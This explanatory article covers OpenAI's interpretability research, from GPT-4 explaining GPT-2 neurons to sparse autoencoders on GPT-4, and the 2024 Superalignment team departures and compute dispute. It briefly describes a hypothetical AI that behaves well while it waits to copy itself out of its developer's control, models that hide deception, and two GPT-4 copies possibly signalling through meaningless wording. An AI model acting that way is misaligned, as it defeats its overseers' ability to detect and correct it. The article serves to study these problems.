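# OpenAI's sparse-autoencoder and automated interpretability research before and after the 2024 safety departures

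## What was OpenAI trying to find inside its models?

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has worked on it since at least 2018. In the first of its two best-known results on language models, from May 2023, its researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. In the second, from June 2024, they split GPT-4's own activity into 16 million "features", patterns they hoped a person could recognise as concepts. Between the two, OpenAI announced and then dissolved its Superalignment team, which was set up to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

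Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's first interpretability group, asked in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* how these networks classify images and translate text better than any program a person can write. Engineers write the algorithm that trains a network, and training sets the numbers inside it. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) explains that engineers can assess a car's safety from the specifications of its parts, but a language model has no comparable list of parts.

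### What happens to a sentence inside a model

Given the words "The cup fell off the table and", a language model has to predict what comes next, and "broke" is a good guess. GPT models are transformers, a type of network that first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At the start, the vector for "and" carries very little information beyond the word itself, but by the end it has to make "broke" a likely prediction.

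In between, the model performs a long series of additions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the vector at each token as a "residual stream", which is the sum of the original vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer is a stage of the computation that reads from the stream and adds its result back in.

Layers come in two alternating kinds. An attention layer moves information between tokens, so in the example it could copy something about "cup" and "fell" into the stream at "and". An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token's stream separately, and this is where the neurons are. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, adds a constant and, in the simplest design, replaces a negative result with zero:

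activation = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the stream, w is the neuron's weights and b is the constant. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the activation and adds it to the stream. If a neuron responded to fragile things falling, it would have a high activation at "and" and would push the stream towards "broke". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

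Researchers can record every one of these activations on every token, and can change any of them to see what happens. But there are a great many of them, and it is hard to tell what they mean. According to Elhage and Nanda's paper, GPT-3 has 96 layers, the stream of a large model can have up to tens of thousands of numbers, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. The stream also has no natural axes. If one rotated it, and rotated the weights that read and write it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything in particular. Neurons looked more promising because the max(0, ·) step acts on each one separately, so rotating them would generally change the model's behavior.

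### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons can be interpreted. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. It gives seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. For the last, the researchers set the weights of replacement neurons by hand, based on their account of how the originals work, and the replacements behaved much like the originals.

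The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron, they got recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it isn't just detecting a shape they share. Language models have the same problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

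Researchers call neurons with several meanings polysemantic. These neurons are hard to label, and they also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons, so labelling every neuron would still miss most of what the model represents.

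### Superposition, and what a feature is meant to be

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron can help represent several features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether this can happen, using networks small enough to check completely. They trained a network to compress a list of artificial features x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and then rebuild the original as x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b). When the features were always active, a network that compressed five features into two numbers kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero most of the time, the network represented more than two features, in directions no longer all at right angles to each other.

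In one arrangement they saw, two features share a single number, with one raising it and the other lowering it, so h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads the first feature back as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). If only the first is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and both readings are right. If the first is at 0.8 and the second at 0.5, then h is 0.3, the readings are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are active in only one case out of 400, and the rest of the time the single number represents both correctly. Korean text and HTTP requests seldom appear together, so their features would be good candidates for sharing a number.

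It is unclear how far this carries over to a model like GPT-4. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks, and neurons can also end up with mixed meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without it, going as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and the neurons still mixed their meanings. They explain this with the example of a single on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that case right and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises the loss, so it favours the ambiguous neuron.

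Either way the neuron is the wrong unit, and the usual replacement is a direction in the space of activations. Word vectors gave an early hint of this: subtract "man" from "king", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". In general form, an activation vector x is approximately

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. There can be far more directions than neurons, provided that nearly all the f's are zero on any given piece of text. That proviso is plausible, since a sentence about a broken cup involves very few of the concepts a model can represent. It is also what makes the directions recoverable, and the sparse autoencoder, the separate network that OpenAI later trained on GPT-4's activations, relies on it.

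A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers hope corresponds to one human-understandable concept. OpenAI's 2024 wording is "patterns of activity that we hope are human interpretable". The toy-model paper considers three working definitions and leans towards one, roughly a property of the input to which a sufficiently large model would devote a neuron of its own, but warns against settling on it too early. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A figure such as 16 million is therefore the size of a dictionary that researchers chose to train, not a count of the concepts in GPT-4, and it's not obvious that such a count exists.

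### Why alignment researchers wanted to look inside

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The raters see only the answers. A model that screens job applications might give sensible-looking verdicts while relying on applicants' names, and someone reading the verdicts one by one would be unlikely to notice. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced the GPT-2 work in May 2023, similarly justifies the project by saying that outputs may not reveal whether a model uses biased heuristics or engages in deception.

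Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, extended this worry in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He expected AI systems to take over much of the work of alignment research. One candidate for that job might be honest, while another behaves identically as it waits for a chance to copy itself out of the company's control. Ratings of their behavior couldn't distinguish the two. He wanted "validation" methods, which provide evidence that is kept out of training so that training never selects a model for passing them. Examining a model's internals is a natural candidate.

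Leike called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He said researchers might solve alignment from behaviour alone, and that a complete understanding of the internals would not by itself align a superintelligence. He also said the field had no "slam dunk" results on language models yet. Asked what would count as one, he described learning something nobody knew before about a GPT-4-sized reward model (the model that scores answers during training), ideally some bad behaviour that it was encouraging. This is a fair standard for judging OpenAI's later results, since Leike was running the programme when he set it. He still thought interpretability was worth trying because researchers have a perfect brain scanner for these systems, and he said it would be crazy not to use it.

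### OpenAI's first interpretability group

OpenAI had already made one serious attempt at this, on images. Olah led its interpretability team from 2018 to 2020, according to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The team's Circuits project, which *Zoom In* introduced, was based on the idea that networks consist of understandable features, joined by their weights into circuits, which are small sets of connected units that together carry out an identifiable task. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector combines features for wheels and windows. The team also found neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's model for connecting images and text, that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name.

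All of this took a lot of manual effort. *Zoom In* describes thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons and acknowledges that this work covered only a small part of one vision model.

Olah left in 2020 over concerns about AI safety, along with the OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic. Much of the theoretical work moved with him, and Anthropic published both the residual-stream paper and the superposition paper. It is less clear how many of his colleagues followed. Of the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, Shan Carter is listed with Olah on Anthropic's October 2023 paper, while Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh were still publishing from OpenAI in May 2023.

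The contributions statement in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Cammarata with the initial idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons. The idea addressed the labour of explaining them by hand, since GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons. By his own account in *William S's Shortform*, William Saunders helped turn the idea into a working method and later managed a team of four working on language-model features. Saunders belonged to the alignment team that became Superalignment.

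### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The team's stated goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher first, then run it at great scale to work on those problems.

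To align that first system, OpenAI proposed to develop a training method that would work even where humans can't judge the output, validate the resulting model, and stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the techniques detected them. Automated interpretability, which uses a language model to write and score explanations of another model's internal units, was part of the validation stage, where it would be used to search for "problematic internals".

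Leike told Filan that other labs had not put the same emphasis on automation. Automation suited the team's broader bet on finding ways to turn computing power into alignment, because an automated method produces more when it runs on more machines. Leike also conceded that neurons were "not quite the right thing to interpret". The field needed both a better unit and a way to scale, and he thought it reasonable to believe that finding the unit was much harder.

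OpenAI therefore committed 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", to be spent over the four years. Leike said the compute secured to date included everything the company then had access to and everything it had on order, and he thought it plausible that the commitment exceeded all other investment in alignment combined. As worded, the promise fixed the amount as of July 2023, so its share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink with each later purchase. When Filan asked whether the proportion would hold, Leike said that it depended on how things went, and that he was optimistic about getting more if the team could use it well. The team had about 20 people at the time, and he expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year.

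The main events from the first neuron explanations to the GPT-4 features were these:

- 9 May 2023: OpenAI publishes GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2.
- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team.
- 4 October 2023: Anthropic publishes its sparse-autoencoder results on a one-layer language model.
- 15 February 2024: Saunders resigns from OpenAI.
- May 2024: Leike and Sutskever leave and OpenAI dissolves the team, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.
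- 6 June 2024: OpenAI publishes the 16 million features from GPT-4.

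## How did GPT-4 write explanations for GPT-2's neurons?

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then tried to predict when the neuron would fire using only that explanation. OpenAI ran this procedure on every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons in each.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

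To give GPT-4 examples of text that activated each neuron, OpenAI first ran a large sample of text through GPT-2 and recorded the activations. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI used 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data and picked the five with the highest activations for each neuron. Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20, so the numbers may have varied between experiments.

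GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list, with one token per line and the neuron's activation beside it, along with a few worked examples for other neurons. It then wrote a short description, sometimes as simple as "days of the week".

A simulator, also GPT-4, then received the explanation and text that the explainer hadn't seen, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

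Suppose an invented neuron responds when something fragile has fallen and the text hasn't yet mentioned the outcome. GPT-4 first explains it as "words about falling", and later as "a fragile object has fallen and the outcome is still to come". On five tokens the numbers might look like this:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from the first explanation | Predicted from the second |
|---|---|---|---|
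| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cup | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| fell | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| and | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| broke | 0 | 3 | 2 |

With a for the real activations, s for the simulated ones, and ā and s̄ for their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

The real activations average 4, so they differ from their average by −4, −2, 4, 6 and −4. The first set of predictions averages 3, with differences of −3, −3, 7, −1 and 0. Multiplying the two lists of differences token by token and adding the products gives 40. The squared differences add up to 88 and 68, so r = 40 / √(88 × 68), or about 0.52. The first explanation scores lower mainly because of "and", where the neuron fires most strongly but the simulator predicts almost no activation. For the second explanation, the same calculation gives 68 / √(88 × 56), or about 0.97.

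A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation to them. Multiplying every prediction by ten would not change the score.

A high correlation still doesn't establish that the explanation captures what the neuron does for GPT-2. For that OpenAI had a second measure, the ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. The researchers overwrote the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved. They then did the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation:

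ablation score = 1 − (change when using simulated activations) / (change when using the average)

The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves GPT-2's output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as replacing them with their average would. This takes many more runs of the model, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activations, after checking that it was a reasonable proxy.

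OpenAI also considered that two copies of GPT-4 might communicate through wording that predicts activations well but means nothing to a person. It asked people to judge explanations, and they preferred the ones that scored well.

### What the scores looked like

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of its explanations scored poorly, but that over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of all the neurons. OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, though its contributions statement mentions exceptions such as neurons for similes and one that responds when a pattern breaks.

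The average neuron did far worse. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for layer 10, which OpenAI used for a comparison, and scores fell with depth. Lee and colleagues got a similar average, 0.12, when they ran OpenAI's original prompt on ten random neurons from each layer with GPT-4 as the explainer. But they had to use GPT-3.5 as the simulator, because simulation needs the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, and OpenAI's public interface didn't provide those for GPT-4.

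Low scores could mean that GPT-4 was poor at explaining neurons or that the neurons had no short explanation. There is some evidence for both.

OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, and they did better than GPT-4. More capable explainers raised the average score, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the gain as slow. Revision also helped. OpenAI asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanation, checked how the neuron responded to them, and had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation accordingly. This is roughly the step from "words about falling" to the longer description above.

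Lee and colleagues replaced the prompt's long list of tokens and activation values with the plain excerpt, followed by a list of the tokens that had activated the neuron most. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 writing the explanations, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the noise. So the original format had been limiting GPT-3.5's explanations but made little difference to GPT-4's.

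The best evidence that neurons were the problem came from an experiment by OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who looked for directions in activation space instead of explaining single neurons. The procedure starts with a random direction, which GPT-4 explains and simulates. The procedure then holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the direction so that its real activations match them more closely. It repeats these steps with a new explanation each time.

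In layer 10, the directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, higher than roughly 98.5% of the neurons scored, while the neurons averaged 0.147. The directions' advantage is somewhat inflated because the procedure optimises the same score that it reports. GPT-2 may also make little use of a direction that is easy to describe. Still, the result showed that explainable directions exist in a layer where most neurons are close to unexplainable, and sparse autoencoders are meant to find such directions in large numbers.

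Scores dropped sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger subject models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. This was a worse problem for OpenAI, which eventually wanted to interpret its largest models, partly to catch the kind of deception that worried Leike.

In 2023 GPT-4 explained a weaker model, GPT-2, but no much stronger model is available to explain the newest one. If the explainer is only as capable as the model it explains, researchers also need to know that they can trust it. In a passage of the 2023 paper quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI hoped that smaller, trustworthy models would be good enough to do a full audit, or would at least teach researchers enough to design a better audit.

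The explanations describe which text makes a neuron fire but not what effect its firing has, so even a perfect score would leave out part of what an auditor needs to know. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the explanation and its score would be the same in either case.

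### Why a broad explanation can still score well

An explanation's recall is the share of the neuron's firings that it covers, and its precision is the share of the cases it covers in which the neuron fires. For example, a neuron might fire 100 times in a text, always at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", while the word "stop" appears 1,000 times in all. The explanation "the word stop" covers all 100 firings, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 10%.

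Gao found a real unit like this during OpenAI's 2023 project, and the contributions statement credits him with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. A year later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to criticize their own group's earlier method. An explanation that covered every "stop" had scored highly, and they concluded that the score depends disproportionately on recall.

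A wrong explanation can score well because of the text used for scoring. According to Huang and colleagues, each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", so a simulator that predicts the neuron fires on "stop" gets them right. The random five probably don't contain "stop", so the simulator correctly predicts no activation. An excerpt with "please stop" would expose the mistake but rarely appears.

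Huang and colleagues worked out how seldom. If a fraction p of excerpts contains a word that the explanation wrongly covers, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in a thousand contains the word, the error would go unpenalized for about 199 neurons out of 200.

The researchers then tested the precision and recall of the explanations on 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether the neuron fired. They also collected text on which the neuron did fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered it. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50.

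One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, higher scores from OpenAI's method didn't go with better results on this test (the correlation was −0.1).

Recall of 0.50 looks low for a score that is supposed to favour recall, probably because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. An explanation can have excellent recall on the strongest activations and miss most of the weak ones.

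Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, so the weaker activations matter as well. The text that produces those weaker activations is often quite different from the text behind the strongest ones. The paper proposes describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, which suits the polysemantic neurons of the previous section better than a single phrase does.

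Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons do what their labels suggest. For a neuron labelled "years", they might give GPT-2 the prompt "The year after 2023 is" while replacing that neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested play this role. This is a demanding test for one of 307,200 neurons, because a model can spread a year over many neurons and lose little when one of them changes. But the result does mean that a neuron labelled "years" is not a reliable place to edit a model's knowledge of years.

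### Measuring precision without GPT-4

Scoring explanations on much more text would expose the misleading cases. Gao and colleagues considered measuring precision this way but judged it "extremely expensive" with GPT-4 as the simulator. If a misleading word appears in one excerpt in a thousand, a researcher has to simulate about a thousand random excerpts to find it once, whereas the 2023 method simulated ten in total. The simulations have to be repeated for each unit, and by 2024 the group had millions of units. The units had also become sparser and more specific, which makes overly broad explanations more common.

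The researchers used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a 2023 method by Foote and colleagues that uses no language model as explainer or simulator. It starts with a few passages that activate the unit and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a meaningless padding token. If the unit still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. For the "stop" unit, the result should be two patterns, "don't stop" and "can't stop". A computer can check such patterns against huge amounts of text with very little computation.

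Token patterns are less expressive than English explanations, and can't describe sarcasm or a passage in which something fragile has fallen. Gao and colleagues used these patterns to score the latents (individual units) of their sparse autoencoders, and acknowledged that the patterns capture only very simple behaviour. They left finding a way to estimate the precision of English explanations with little compute to future work.

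Atkinson and Feucht describe another method, Summarize and Score, from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. It has a language model generate text that fits the explanation, then checks whether the unit fires more on that text than on unrelated text. An explanation of "the word stop" would score badly, because the unit wouldn't fire on most of the generated sentences. The researchers tested the method on artificial units whose correct descriptions they already knew, and it recovered 88% of the descriptions. The passages it searched for examples came from the same dataset as those descriptions, which probably made the task easier.

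### The Transformer Debugger

In March 2024 the Superalignment team released a tool that combines the automated neuron explanations with sparse autoencoders. According to the announcement, OpenAI's *Transformer Debugger*, the tool helps researchers investigate why a small language model behaves as it does on a particular prompt, and they can start exploring before writing any code.

OpenAI's demonstration videos use a well-known puzzle for GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A user can ask the debugger why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". The tool lists the neurons, attention heads and autoencoder latents that contributed to the choice, with an automatically generated explanation of what most strongly activates each one. The user can then trace the connections between these components, or change part of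 the computation and see whether the answer changes. In this example, the user finds "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the end. A user can also ask why a head attends to one token rather than another.

Being able to intervene matters because the explanations are weak. An automated label such as "names of people" may be too broad, but the user can treat it as a guess about where to look and test it on the prompt at hand.

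The tool's release covers GPT-2 models and their autoencoders but not the larger GPT-4, according to documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The release includes the viewer, a server that runs the model, and a collection of the texts that most strongly activate each component.

### Who took the method further

The first improvement was lower cost. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source language models and tools, published a pipeline for explaining the features of sparse autoencoders. It estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 using Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated that earlier methods would cost around $200,000, or 13 cents a feature. At that rate, explaining the 16 million features that OpenAI extracted from GPT-4 would have cost about $2 million.

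Transluce, an interpretability organisation, used OpenAI's scoring method to train a better explainer. Its researchers generated many candidate descriptions of each unit, ranked them by how well they let a simulator predict the unit's activations, and trained a new model on the highest-ranked ones. The resulting model has only 8 billion parameters but wrote better descriptions than GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. However, the improvement was measured by the same correlation between simulated and real activations, so the objection about recall still applies unless the scoring text includes enough misleading cases.

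MAIA, a system from a team led by Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann, departs further from the original design. It works on image models, and Atkinson and Feucht present it as an extension of OpenAI's method. The explainer, a version of GPT-4 that can see images, can generate a picture, edit it, look at how the neuron responds and plan another experiment, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of examples. If it suspects that a neuron detects dogs, it can replace the dog with a cat and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which is close to what a human researcher would do. On artificial neurons with known functions, human judges marginally preferred its explanations to those written by people with the same tools. Atkinson and Feucht nevertheless consider the OpenAI paper's evaluation more principled.

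Later work has focused more on checking explanations than on producing them. *Beyond Top Activations*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, still considers it unclear how reliable automated explanations are and which methods produce the best ones. It also criticizes the usual human check, in which paid raters look at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the label fits. Like the 2023 score, this check misses cases where the label applies but the neuron does not activate, because raters never see them. The paper proposes using a model to choose the most informative inputs for raters, so that a study can look beyond the top activations and remain affordable.

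A related project, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, examines whether a neuron would get the same label if the researchers had used a different dataset. Its method repeats the labelling across datasets and reports a set of candidate concepts with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. For a neuron with several meanings, this set is less misleading than a single phrase.

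OpenAI's original prompts have remained in use outside the company. Johnny Lin adapted them for newer explainers as *oai_token-act-pair*, which runs on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of language models. This version can produce poor explanations even with a much newer explainer than the 2023 one. In 2026, the site showed a GPT-2 small neuron that GPT-4 Turbo had explained as "partial or full words with a value of 1 or higher", which describes the list of numbers in the prompt and almost nothing about the text. The entry had no score.

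OpenAI's own public tools changed much less. When Ecosyste.ms indexed the code for the neuron explanations in September 2024, the code had last changed on 6 March. In the index's 2025 record of the Transformer Debugger, the last change was on 4 June 2024, two days before OpenAI published the GPT-4 features. OpenAI may have kept newer versions private, but outside researchers had to build their own.

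## Who left OpenAI's interpretability team in 2024, and who stayed?

Most of the people who managed OpenAI's interpretability research left the company in 2024, but most of those who ran the experiments stayed. Three of those who stayed were still publishing from OpenAI in the last two months of 2025. The departures centred on one week in May 2024, when both leaders of the Superalignment team resigned and OpenAI closed it, but the team had been losing people and influence for some time.

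### From November 2023 to May 2024

In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team and sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and said he regretted his part. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that Sutskever never came back to work and had no role in directing the team after that month, although he remained an employee until May 2024.

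William Saunders, who had led the neuron-explanation project with Jeffrey Wu, resigned in February 2024. That September, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most jobs people do (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He said the company had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing. He didn't describe any disagreement over interpretability.

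Sutskever's departure became public in the week of 13 May. Jan Leike, the other leader, posted "I resigned" on 15 May and explained why two days later in a thread on X, as Popular Science reported. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research. But he wrote that he had long disagreed with its leadership about the company's core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He ended the thread, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted, by telling the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the culture.

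News of the team's dissolution came out the same day, 17 May. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research teams, a change it had begun "weeks ago". Kahn reported that after Leike resigned, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts could be true if managers had planned the change for weeks and most of the team learned of it only at the end. In that case, the resignations were not the whole cause of the dissolution.

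Altman conceded that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer reply saying the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns and calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on making future ones safe. It's unclear where that left interpretability. The research involves experiments on existing models, but the Superalignment team had wanted it mainly for checking systems that nobody had built yet.

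Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across the company, according to Axios, and both companies and OpenAI argued that safety work benefits from being done throughout the company. Critics replied that a dedicated team can more easily get resources and be heard when the company makes decisions. OpenAI's Superalignment team was a dedicated team, but it doesn't seem to have gotten the resources.

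### What happened to the 20% of compute

All of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised over four years. It got a share of OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra processors between reviews, but OpenAI's leadership routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

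The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said that access got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, and that Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue for the team's share. Another said the problem had existed from the start. If that person is right, OpenAI had failed to provide the compute it promised even while one of its cofounders was leading the team.

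In April 2026, The New Yorker cited four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, in passages quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. They put the team's actual share of OpenAI's compute at between 1% and 2%, and a researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

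Whether 1% or 2% broke the promise depends on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023. The promise might have meant 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total, either spread evenly at 5 a year or starting at 1 or 2 a year with most left to the fourth year. OpenAI's compute was also growing. If it had doubled, 1% to 2% of it would be 2 to 4 units, still below the 5 a year that an even spread would require. Only the reading that leaves nearly everything to the last year fits the reported figures, and it's hard to reconcile with Murati's reported remark or with OpenAI closing the team after ten months.

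Most of this evidence is anonymous. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or for their vested shares, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees who criticised the company could lose their shares. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Some of Kahn's sources may also have spoken to The New Yorker, so the two reports may not be independent. But Leike and Saunders made the same general complaint under their own names. Saunders told the Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

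OpenAI has not publicly accepted that it broke the promise. In the summer of 2024, Senator Schatz and other senators wrote to ask how the company was dedicating 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, or what the actual percentage was if it wasn't. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). On 1 August, Altman wrote in a post carried by NDTV that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

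That differs from the original promise, which was for superintelligence alignment. A commitment to safety efforts across the company could also cover filtering ChatGPT's answers or testing a product before release, so OpenAI could keep it without giving interpretability anything. In 2026 OpenAI disputed The New Yorker's statement that researchers believed the company was reserving better hardware for profit-making work.

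None of these reports specifies how much the compute shortage affected interpretability. The group had enough compute to train its GPT-4 autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of text. Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, but didn't describe those ideas.

### What the June 2024 paper shows about timing

OpenAI published its GPT-4 features on 6 June 2024, twenty days after the news of the Superalignment team's dissolution. On the paper's first page, Gao and colleagues credit the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team". In the acknowledgements, they thank Leike and Sutskever for leading the Superalignment team and creating the environment that made the work possible, and David Farhi, another OpenAI researcher, "for supporting our work after their departure".

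The project was under way by mid-February. Saunders resigned on 15 February, and the paper thanks him for an early version of the tool for viewing the autoencoder's features. The reference list shows that the researchers consulted two online sources on 21 and 24 May, so they were still writing at least a week after OpenAI closed their team.

Farhi's support therefore shows that somebody at OpenAI let the researchers finish and release their work, but not that the company would have started such a project in June 2024. The group had probably done the expensive part, training many autoencoders of different sizes, while the old team still existed. To understand what came next, it is more useful to look at who started new projects at OpenAI.

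### Who had gone by the end of the year

By late August, Wu and Steven Bills had also left. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, lists them and John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, among eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike. Her main source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He estimated that about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout, and said he couldn't speak to all of their reasons.

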